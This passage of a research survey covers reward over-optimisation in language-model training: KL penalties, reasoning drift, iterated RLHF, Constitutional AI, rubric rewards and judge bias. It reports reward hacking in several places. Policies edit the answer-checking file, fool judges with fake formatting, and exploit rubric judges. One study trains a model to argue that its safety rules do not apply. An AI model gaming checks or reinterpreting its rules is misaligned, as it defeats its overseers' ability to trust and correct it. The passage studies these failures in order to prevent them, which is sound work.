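To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The larger model's scores on text written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which means they had light tails. They also searched for text that this model would give an extreme score. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

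The proof shows that bad policies with a tiny divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. Capping the reward rules out this failure, but it doesn't prevent the milder exploit in the earlier example, which needed a lead of only 2 points.

### Weakening the penalty in reasoning training

Much recent training rewards a model when its answer passes a fixed check, such as matching the known solution to a mathematics problem. This reward is harder to exploit, and the penalty can hinder learning because the model may need long chains of reasoning that the reference would rarely write. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps when the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference dominates the objective.

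According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while the Kimi K2 team kept it for stability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakens it where the original model gave no next token a high probability. On addition problems, this worked better than the standard penalty.

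Whether dropping the penalty is safe depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, starting from an accuracy of 37.5 per cent:

| Source of reward | Accuracy with no penalty | Accuracy with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that checks the answer | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model that judges the answer | 1.9% | 55.5% |

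Without a penalty, the policy's true accuracy collapsed even though the judge had access to the correct answer. In the same experiment, a smaller policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. With the fixed rule, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy from 52 to 44 per cent.

Even when the check is perfect, the penalty affects which correct solutions the policy writes. If every correct solution earns 1 and every wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all correct solutions by the same factor. So if the reference writes readable correct solutions three times as often as garbled correct ones, the optimal policy does too, for any positive β. At β = 0, a policy that writes only garbled correct solutions scores as well as one that writes only readable ones.

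### Language drift under verifiable rewards

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (October 2026) measure drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's language, in both its reasoning and its answers. They prove that training on the final answer alone allows unlimited drift, because the reward ignores the reasoning. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions allows only limited drift.

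They also prove that, for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. They conclude that developers may not be able to keep a model's reasoning readable, and so easier to monitor, without losing performance. As evidence, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

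The proof depends heavily on how Sullivan and Koller define drift. Ignore the reasoning for a moment, and suppose people answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time. A model that answers more reliably counts as having drifted, even if its wording is perfectly ordinary:

| Model's accuracy | Divergence from human to model (their measure) | Divergence from model to human (as in the usual penalty) |
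|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 99.9% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 99.99% | 1.34 | 0.22 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 0.22 |

On their measure, perfect accuracy requires unlimited drift, because a perfectly accurate model never makes the mistakes that people sometimes make. The usual penalty measures divergence in the other direction, and a model can then be perfectly accurate under any cap above 0.22. Harder problems need a higher cap. If people solved a problem once in a million attempts, the cap would have to be above 13.8.

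Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but reply that a model which writes a human's mistaken reasoning and then gives the right answer has changed what the reasoning means. They also note that the theorem does not show how much a given cap would reduce reward, and that they have not yet tested it in experiments.

Their experiments instead examine when drift occurs. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, by imitation and by rewarding correct answers, and asked other models to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, which could barely solve the problems at first, reasoning learned from rewards was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning was about equally easy to follow either way. Separate reward-trained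 runs of Llama and Gemma were also harder for one another to follow, which suggests that each drifted in its own direction. These results support the view that drift accompanies learning new skills, but they come from only three models and one set of problems.

### Adding a discriminator trained on demonstrations

If a penalty on overall divergence restrains useful and harmful changes alike, a more selective signal might do better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, called a *discriminator*, to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The reward is the product of two numbers:

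reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × (discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration)

A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks, and a correct answer gets little if the discriminator can easily tell that it came from the policy. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes, while the demonstrations stay fixed.

This method raised accuracy on repairing faulty programs from 50 to 65 per cent while keeping the edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the programs from scratch.

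A harder test used arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could earn the reward by altering the file that checked its answer. The demonstrations here came from another language model rather than from people, and one in ten included this kind of cheating. With the check alone, the policy cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, even with KL penalties at β = 0.001 or 0.01. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1 per cent, and accuracy on the real puzzles rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

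Damani and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to the fact that it works on one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A cheating output can reuse most of the reference model's wording, so its divergence stays low. The penalty may also have failed because β was too small. At β = 0.01, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of an output by e¹⁰⁰ for each extra point of reward, which leaves almost no restraint on a cheat that succeeds where an honest attempt fails. The comparison therefore shows that weak penalties fail, but it doesn't show what a strong one would have done.

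The discriminator's advantage is that it responds to how often a behavior occurs. If nine in ten of the policy's passing outputs cheat but only one in ten demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator gives a cheating output a 0.1 probability of being a demonstration and an honest one 0.9, so honest solutions receive nine times the reward. In training, cheating increased around the thirtieth step and then fell back to almost nothing.

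The method needs demonstrations that are mostly good, and it can be unstable because the reward changes as the discriminator learns. When Damani and colleagues used it to train a model to write stories and showed the discriminator whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. Training was steadier when the discriminator saw short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead.

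## Retraining the reward model on new human labels

Like the discriminator described above, a reward model can keep learning as the policy changes. Developers ask people to compare the policy's latest answers, then train the reward model on those comparisons.

### Why a frozen reward model goes out of date

A reward model learns from answers that the starting policy wrote, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes, which is one cause of over-optimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels on the starting policy's answers do not solve this. With unlimited labels, the reward model becomes the best available approximation of human preferences on those answers, but a different approximation would usually suit the later policy better. The argument assumes that the reward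 model cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, which is realistic.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length x, in hundreds of words:

U(x) = 4x − x²

An answer's quality peaks at 4 points at 200 words and falls to 0 at 400. The reward model can't learn this curve because it can only learn a fixed number of points per hundred words, w, so it gives an answer of x hundred words a score of wx. If the starting policy writes 100-word answers, which are worth 3 points, the model learns w = 3. It scores those answers correctly, but it would give 12 points to a 400-word answer worth 0.

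Reward models can transfer poorly even between batches of data from the same project. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in production, reports that its reward models predicted people's choices in later batches only 55 to 60 per cent of the time for static chats and 50 to 55 per cent for interactive ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Retraining on a new batch improved accuracy on that batch without reducing it on older ones.

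Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old labels instead of collecting new ones. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one answer in a labelled pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. This performed significantly better than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But if the starting policy almost never wrote answers like the current ones, a few pairs carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes noisy. In the example, reweighting labels on 100-word answers would not show what people think of 400-word ones.

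### The policy's influence on its judge

*Iterated RLHF* collects the missing labels in rounds. In each round, people label answers from the current policy, and then the reward model and the policy are trained again. This creates a feedback loop, because the policy's answers determine which evidence the reward model learns from.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and its parameters θ determine which answers people label. The reward model is the follower, and fitting it to those labels gives it the parameters φ\*(θ). The policy's objective is J(θ, φ\*(θ)), the average score from the refitted reward model minus the usual KL penalty.

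Since θ affects this objective in two places, its gradient has two parts:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ\*/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second measures how a change in the policy would alter the next reward model, and thereby the policy's score. Gauthier and colleagues call this *parameter steering*, and standard iterated RLHF leaves it out.

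In the length example, if the policy writes answers of length x and the reward model refits to their true quality, then w = U(x)/x = 4 − x. The ordinary part of the gradient is w. The steering part is −x, because the score is w times x and each extra hundred words lowers w by 1.

| Length (hundreds of words) | True quality | Ordinary part | Steering part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
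| 2 | 4 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

A policy that follows only the ordinary part keeps lengthening its answers until they reach 400 words and are worthless. (The example leaves out the KL penalty, which would stop it sooner.) A policy that follows the total stops at 200 words, the best length. After every refit, the reward model scores the current answers exactly right but is wrong about slightly longer ones, so testing it on the newest labels would not reveal the mistake.

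Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. In their account, a high score given in error trains the policy in the same way as a deserved one, so the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. New labels may correct that error, but by then the policy is already moving towards other answers that nobody has labelled.

Anticipating the refit helps because the labels are accurate. In the example, the refitted score wx always equals the quality U(x), so a policy that maximises the score after refitting also maximises quality. If the labellers were biased towards length, as the reward model is, anticipating the refit would not help.

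### Correcting for the influence

The remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, puts the missing term back. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by how much training on an answer would change that answer's own score:

corrected score = r − γ (r − U) s

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, U is the answer's true quality, s measures how sensitive the score is to training on that answer, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two answers both score 8, but their true qualities are 8 and 5. With γ = 0.1 and s = 2, the first score stays at 8 and the second drops to 7.4. An answer scored below its true quality would gain points.

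Nobody knows U during training, so a second version of the correction estimates the error from two successive reward models. If retraining lowers an answer's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the correction in simulations where they knew the true quality and used it in the formula. In one, only three of the 50 numbers that made up an action affected quality, and the reward model was a weighted sum. Standard training increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers and quality fell, while corrected training came close to the optimum. In another, the reward model was a small neural network trained on the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy approached the best action and then drifted away, while the corrected one converged on it.

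Further runs suggest that the correction is not always necessary. Using a larger network, with 256 units per layer instead of 32, largely eliminated the collapse under standard training. Keeping the latest 500 samples did not reliably prevent it, but keeping every sample let the small network approach the optimum. The length example suggests why capacity and memory both matter. A reward model that could fit a curve would find the best length from labels at three different lengths, but only if it still had the labels from all three.

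The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen Llama model provided the labels in place of humans. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

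| Correction compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the stand-in's judgments | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Estimated from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The larger win is hard to interpret. The version that achieved it used the stand-in's ratings of all eight candidates, whereas standard training used only its rating of the chosen answer, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. The stand-in also rated answers by the probability it assigned to their wording rather than their truth, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to the original Llama model, as a KL penalty would.

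The version without extra judgments is a fairer test, and its advantage is small. Each method had only one training run, and training updated only the reward model's final scoring layer.

The theory also assumes that the reward model's training loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points in a neural-network simulation, and it held at none of them. Even so, the approximate correction usually changed the policy in nearly the same direction as the exact formula.

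### Keeping old comparisons and restarting the policy

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of the process with a small policy of 410 million parameters. A much larger reward model judged answers to 1,000 instructions per round in place of human labellers.

Retraining helped whichever comparisons Wolf and colleagues kept. With only the first reward model, true quality fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, true quality stayed positive even at large distances. Training on the comparisons from every round worked best, mainly because it used more data. Sampling from all the rounds while keeping the total number of comparisons constant was only slightly better than using the newest round alone.

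They also compared three ways of starting each round. Restarting the policy from its original state was the most reliable. When they carried the trained policy over instead, it drifted further from the original over the rounds and did not recover after over-optimising in the second. Its average quality stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while a restarted policy trained on similarly sampled comparisons kept improving. The third method started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. It improved steadily but did not catch up with restarting.

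Restarting the policy discards what it has learned, but the reward model retains the information from labels on the policy's answers. Restarting also keeps the reference model fixed. Even so, improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. The simulated labellers applied the same standard throughout, which real people might not do.

### Models trained on their own output

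Research on *model collapse*, the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on their own output, gives another reason to keep old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of models of text, molecules and faces. Quality fell when each model's output replaced the previous training data. When they instead added the output to the original data and everything generated since, the text models did not get worse, and the face models got worse much more slowly.

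For a simple model that fits a weighted sum to noisy data, they calculated the expected error exactly. If the first model's error is 1, the error after n rounds is n when new data replace old, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² when data accumulate:

| Round | Data replaced | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The noise added in round i affects only one part in i of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error is 1/i², and these contributions add up to no more than about 1.64. The benefit does not come from the amount of data alone, because text models trained on equally large sets of purely generated data still got worse. Accumulation limits the damage but does not undo it, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the final model can be worse than one trained only on real data.

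The original data need not be human for this to work. The text experiments began with children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

These results apply only partly to reward models. In iterated RLHF, people label new answers every round, so the reward model still learns from human judgments rather than a model's, even if old comparisons are discarded. This may be why Wolf and colleagues saw improvement even when they kept only the newest round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists two remedies, accumulating old data and regularly adding new real data, and iterated RLHF can use both.

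In the model-collapse calculation, errors are random noise, whereas a policy trained for reward moves towards whichever errors raise its score. Old comparisons still hold for the answers people saw, but they may not cover the answers the policy writes next. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human selection of the generated data to future work.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that if a model repeatedly trains on its outputs that people select, the average reward rises but the variance of the reward shrinks towards zero. Reusing real data at each step stabilizes the process.

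That analysis holds people's preferences fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let them drift towards whatever the model shows people. Without other data, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and preferences shift to match it. Mixing in enough data from a fixed source leads to a single stable outcome wherever the process starts. The proof's worst-case bounds require the selected outputs to make up less than a sixth of the training data.

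New human labels are a weaker anchor if the policy has already changed what people like. Older labels preserve earlier preferences, but they can hold a model to standards that people have since abandoned for good reasons. *CharacterFlywheel* showed no conflict between old and new labels, since its reward models learned new batches without losing accuracy on old ones.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

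Some recent methods update the reward model during training using only what the policy produces. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next word. For each prompt, the reward model scores a group of answers, then trains on a pair with its highest-scoring answer as preferred and its lowest-scoring one as rejected.

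The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 per cent to 77.4 per cent with a policy based on Qwen2.5 and to 78.6 per cent with one based on Llama 3. The Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, rose from 28.4 to 34.5 per cent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate to 25.4 per cent, so the states carried useful information.

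The language model inside this reward model stays frozen, and only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states can change. The method gradually reduces the weight on the frozen model's output to a set minimum and gives more weight to the new signal, so the frozen model restrains the scores less over time.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the whole reward model change. It learns to predict its own average score for answers to each prompt, then trains to raise scores above that prediction and lower scores below it. They call the predicted average an "anchor", but it comes from the reward model's own scores and isn't tied to anything outside the learner.

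Average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent with the better of two policies. It fell to about 69 per cent with a seemingly minor change, using each group's actual average instead of a learned prediction. No outside label was available during training to correct the drop.

Both methods start with a reward model trained on preference data, but this does not constrain later training, as the DNVI agent showed in Diplomacy. Training a reward model on its own rankings can make it score answers more consistently, but if it wrongly scores longer answers higher, its labels will reinforce that error. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem with pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When the two are equally good, the reward model still learns to separate them, possibly by superficial features. In their tests, this pairing left average accuracy almost unchanged.

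A jointly trained reward model can still provide a better training signal than a fixed check. In *RLAnything* (2026), which trains agents to use computers, step-by-step scores from such a model produced better policies than human-written scripts that checked only the outcome.

*MetaRM*, a method from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), trains a model to score written critiques of answers. It uses two streams of data, one with human critiques and one without. In each round, the scoring model trains on fresh samples from the human stream before scoring data from the other. The scoring model changes continually, but it learns from human critiques that the policy cannot alter.

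## AI feedback guided by written principles

In RLAIF, a model compares answers in place of people, so people can write a standard once instead of labelling new answers in every round. The wording can stay the same throughout training, but its effect depends on the model that applies it.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this approach at Anthropic to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. Their constitution had 16 short principles for each of two stages.

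In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. Given a principle drawn at random, the model criticises its answer, for example as an invasion of privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer, then repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until it has made four revisions.
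4. A fresh language model trains on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful anyway.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers, A and B, to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer. If it gives A a probability of 0.8, the label is 0.8. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. A reward model is trained on these comparisons, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

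Three things stayed fixed during reinforcement learning:

- the text of the principles
- the feedback model, which had finished its labelling
- 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were, which the reward model learned from alongside 182,831 AI comparisons of how harmful they were

The policy could still move towards answers unlike any the feedback model had compared. When trained for too long, some policies became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. After seeing these results, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. The principles were therefore fixed only within a training run.

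Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harm labels. The comparison was somewhat tilted towards the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the workers who supplied the older labels had tended to reward evasion.

### Comparisons with human feedback

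Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and asked people to rank the models' answers. A larger PaLM 2 supplied the AI labels, except in the last row, where a small one scored answers directly during training.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
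| Human feedback preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI scoring preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

In a separate test, people rated 88 per cent of a model's answers harmless after training with AI feedback, 76 per cent after training with human feedback and 64 per cent before either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

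A stronger labelling model might explain some of these gains, but it can't explain all of them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that simply training on answers written by a stronger model matched or beat RLAIF. But when the labelling model was no larger than the policy, people still preferred the trained summariser 68 per cent of the time. In the helpful-dialogue test of direct scoring, the judge was a frozen copy of the model the policy started from, so a model can improve using its own judgments if the judge stays fixed.

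By 2026, written principles had become common in model development, and the documents had grown more ambitious. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's 2026 constitution weighs clear rules, which are predictable but can fail in unforeseen situations, against judgment, which can adapt to them. The Swiss model Apertus uses principles derived from Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). *Thomson* (2026) adopts a constitution open to public contribution and describes adherence to it as an aspiration. *Living constitutions* (2026) draws on constitutional law for ways to maintain and amend such documents.

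### One text, different judges

A frozen judge applies a fixed text the same way throughout training. It may make mistakes, and the policy may learn to exploit them, but people can measure those mistakes and the measurements stay valid. If the judge trains along with the policy, it can start rewarding different behaviour under the same sentence. The text is then a weaker anchor, because it constrains training only as far as the judge keeps applying it the same way.

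Suppose the written principles require accurate answers but don't specify a length, and each judge prefers answers about as long as it would write itself. A frozen judge that writes 200-word answers has a fixed bias, and will pull a policy from 300 words towards 200. If the judge is always the latest copy of the policy, its preferred length changes with the policy's. If the policy's answers grow from 300 to 400 words by chance, the judge will also prefer 400 words, and nothing will pull the answers back. Length is then unconstrained, like the constant in the chain of two positions.

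Self-rewarding models are the extreme case of AI feedback because they judge their own outputs. Kimi K2's developers, by contrast, also train its judge on tasks with checkable answers.

Even when the judge is frozen, results depend on which model is used as the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same small model with the same criteria under five judges, and the final scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. Qwen3-4B, an existing model of the same size, scored 0.307, so whether the trained model outscored it depended on the judge.

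In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show how training can change the way a model applies written principles. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution of five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. Part of this training used rewards from a Claude model that checked answers against the constitution. They then rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

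After 120 steps, the model gave harmful answers to these requests about as often as a version that had never learned the constitution. In 92 per cent of those answers, compared with 34 per cent for the other version, the model's reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not restore the refusals.

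In further runs, the Claude judge kept rewarding the model for following the constitution on other prompts. This slowed the change, but the harmful share still reached 65 per cent. The judge did not score the mathematics problems, so it provided no anchor where the model was learning to reinterpret its rules. The model was a policy rather than a judge, but if it had graded its own answers, it would presumably have accepted the same excuses.

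Co-training can also improve a judge. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a judge together with a checker that shares its weights and audits its reasoning. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, this version scored 85.9 per cent, against 79.8 per cent with a separate 27-billion-parameter checker. A frozen copy of the original checker stopped helping early, but performance collapsed when the only training signal was the judge's consistency with itself. *DRACO* (2026) found that a policy could apply a given list of criteria nearly as well as GPT-5.4, but was weaker at the judge's other two jobs. That comparison measured agreement with GPT-5.4 rather than correctness.

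### Judges' preference for their own answers

The length example assumes that judges like answers similar to their own, and several measurements support this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Showing or hiding the models' names changed this bias by only about 8 per cent, and removing the written criteria did not weaken it.

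AI judges' preference for their own answers often extends to answers from related models. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude, Gemini and GPT models were modestly less likely to reject answers from their own family, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every image-reading model it tested, and a preference for related models in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.

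A judge might favour its own answers because they are better, which is why the comparison with outside judges matters. It might also favour them because their wording is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work linking self-preference to the probability the judge assigns to the text. If that is right, careful instructions will not remove the bias, because it comes from the model that applies them.

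A judge may also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such traits can reach the trained model through the judge's scores alone. In one set of eight paired runs, the trained model moved in the judge's direction every time, but the effect reversed under some other conditions.

### Rubrics as rewards

General principles leave a judge a lot of room for interpretation. A *rubric* leaves less, because it lists specific criteria for a good answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each medical or scientific question its own rubric of seven to 20 criteria. In one version, the reward is the weighted share that an answer meets:

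reward = total weight of criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76.

Expert knowledge clearly improved the results. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a policy scored 35.9 per cent when a language model wrote its rubrics from reference answers, and 32.0 per cent when the language model wrote them without. It scored 34.8 per cent with rubrics written by people, and 23.9 per cent when the judge was asked for a single overall grade. Using one generic list for every question also worked poorly, because it missed what each question required.

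GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the measured gains could come from the policy learning to exploit its weaknesses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, then had three leading models from different companies check the results. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three models rejected.

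| Training judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

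### When a fixed list stops working

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with that judge, the three checking models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

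Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding what an answer contained. Criteria of this kind carried 90 per cent of the weight, while criteria about accuracy or things to avoid carried under 9 per cent. The policy could raise its score by adding facts and disclaimers, and lost little for being long or wrong. The evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

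A fixed list of criteria can also stop providing useful information. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes training an image model to show clothes on people. Early in training, the judge marked up to 14 per cent of criteria as failed, but by the 40th step only 3 per cent. When images meet nearly every criterion, the scores barely distinguish better images from worse ones. The reward later fell sharply.

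Some remedies keep the criteria fixed during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step so the policy cannot adapt to one exact list.

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) adjust a rubric's wording until a frozen judge's verdicts agree with known task outcomes, then freeze the rubric too. On customer-service tasks, the rate at which the judge passed failed attempts fell from 17.3 to 11.5 per cent, a difference of only three attempts.

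### Criteria that change with the agent

Two papers from October 2026 instead revise the criteria as training proceeds. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, improve an agent's *harness*, the instructions, tools and memory around a language model, while leaving the language model itself unchanged. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system writes new criteria based on its failures.
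2. A judge that cannot see the outcomes marks whether each attempt satisfied or violated each criterion.
3. The system picks the ten most useful criteria and proposes up to three new harnesses to address them.
4. It adopts the best harness only if the score on separate validation tasks rises by more than a set threshold.

One measure of a criterion's usefulness is how much more often failed attempts violate it than successful ones do. If eight of ten failures and two of ten successes violate a rule to check output files, the difference is 0.6. Once the agent always checks its files, the difference drops to zero and the rule loses its priority.

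The same language model acts as agent, judge and author of the criteria, but it can't change the tasks, their graders or the validation tasks. Average scores on unseen tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B were:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 44.2 |
| Harness improved with a frozen rubric | 44.4 |
| Harness improved with no rubric | 45.8 |
| Harness improved with a changing rubric | 53.7 |

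The changing rubric beat the frozen one in all five kinds of task. Chen and colleagues conclude that a frozen rubric can also be worse than none, but the evidence for this is weaker. The frozen rubric did better than no rubric on information retrieval, software engineering and mathematics, and its lower average came from large losses on office work and coding. The study used the criteria only to suggest changes and chose which ones to keep based on real task results, a safeguard that is missing when a rubric supplies the reward itself.

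Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, revise rubrics that do supply the reward. They first show why the wording matters. In one example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, but the judge credits an answer that only notes that guidelines vary by region. They also deleted the content required by the criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70 per cent.

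The method limits credit to the lowest of three scores, which measure whether the answer satisfies the criterion, contains the required content, and is supported by the evidence. Between stages of training, the system proposes clearer wording for the criteria and gives more weight to the kinds that the policy often fails.

Each proposed revision must pass two tests. First, it must bring verdicts on 20 held-out cases closer to a panel's reference judgments, by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The panel works from the original criteria and does not see the revision. Second, a separate review must find that the revision keeps the original requirement. The original rubric and the reference judgments therefore anchor the text as it changes.

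With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the full method scored 13.0 on the hardest part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6 for standard training with a fixed rubric. Freezing both the rubric's wording and its weights lowered the score by 3.2 points. A new policy trained with the final rubric from the start scored only 9.0, which suggests that the revisions helped because they addressed the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

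The anchors are not fully independent, because GPT-5.4-mini is the training judge, revision author, reviewer and reference panel. The reference judgments may therefore share the weakness that the deletion test exposed. The first test is also lenient, because moving one case from complete disagreement to complete agreement adds 0.05, more than twice the required gain.

PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with expert labels, provides a more independent check. The method answered 78.4 per cent correctly, compared with 72.4 per cent for standard training. But a different training algorithm reached 76.6 per cent without revising the rubric. The two best results differ by nine questions out of 500, and each method had only one training run.

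## Language models that judge their own answers

With a *self-rewarding* language model, each new version of the policy is also the next judge. In most of the methods above, the judge was frozen or was a different model from the policy. If training makes the model a better judge, the next round has better labels, but a bias in its judgment can also carry over.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave it two kinds of seed data. The first was 3,200 prompts with highly ranked answers written by people. The second was 1,630 evaluations of answers, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. A model wrote these evaluations, but the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

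Each round then has four steps:

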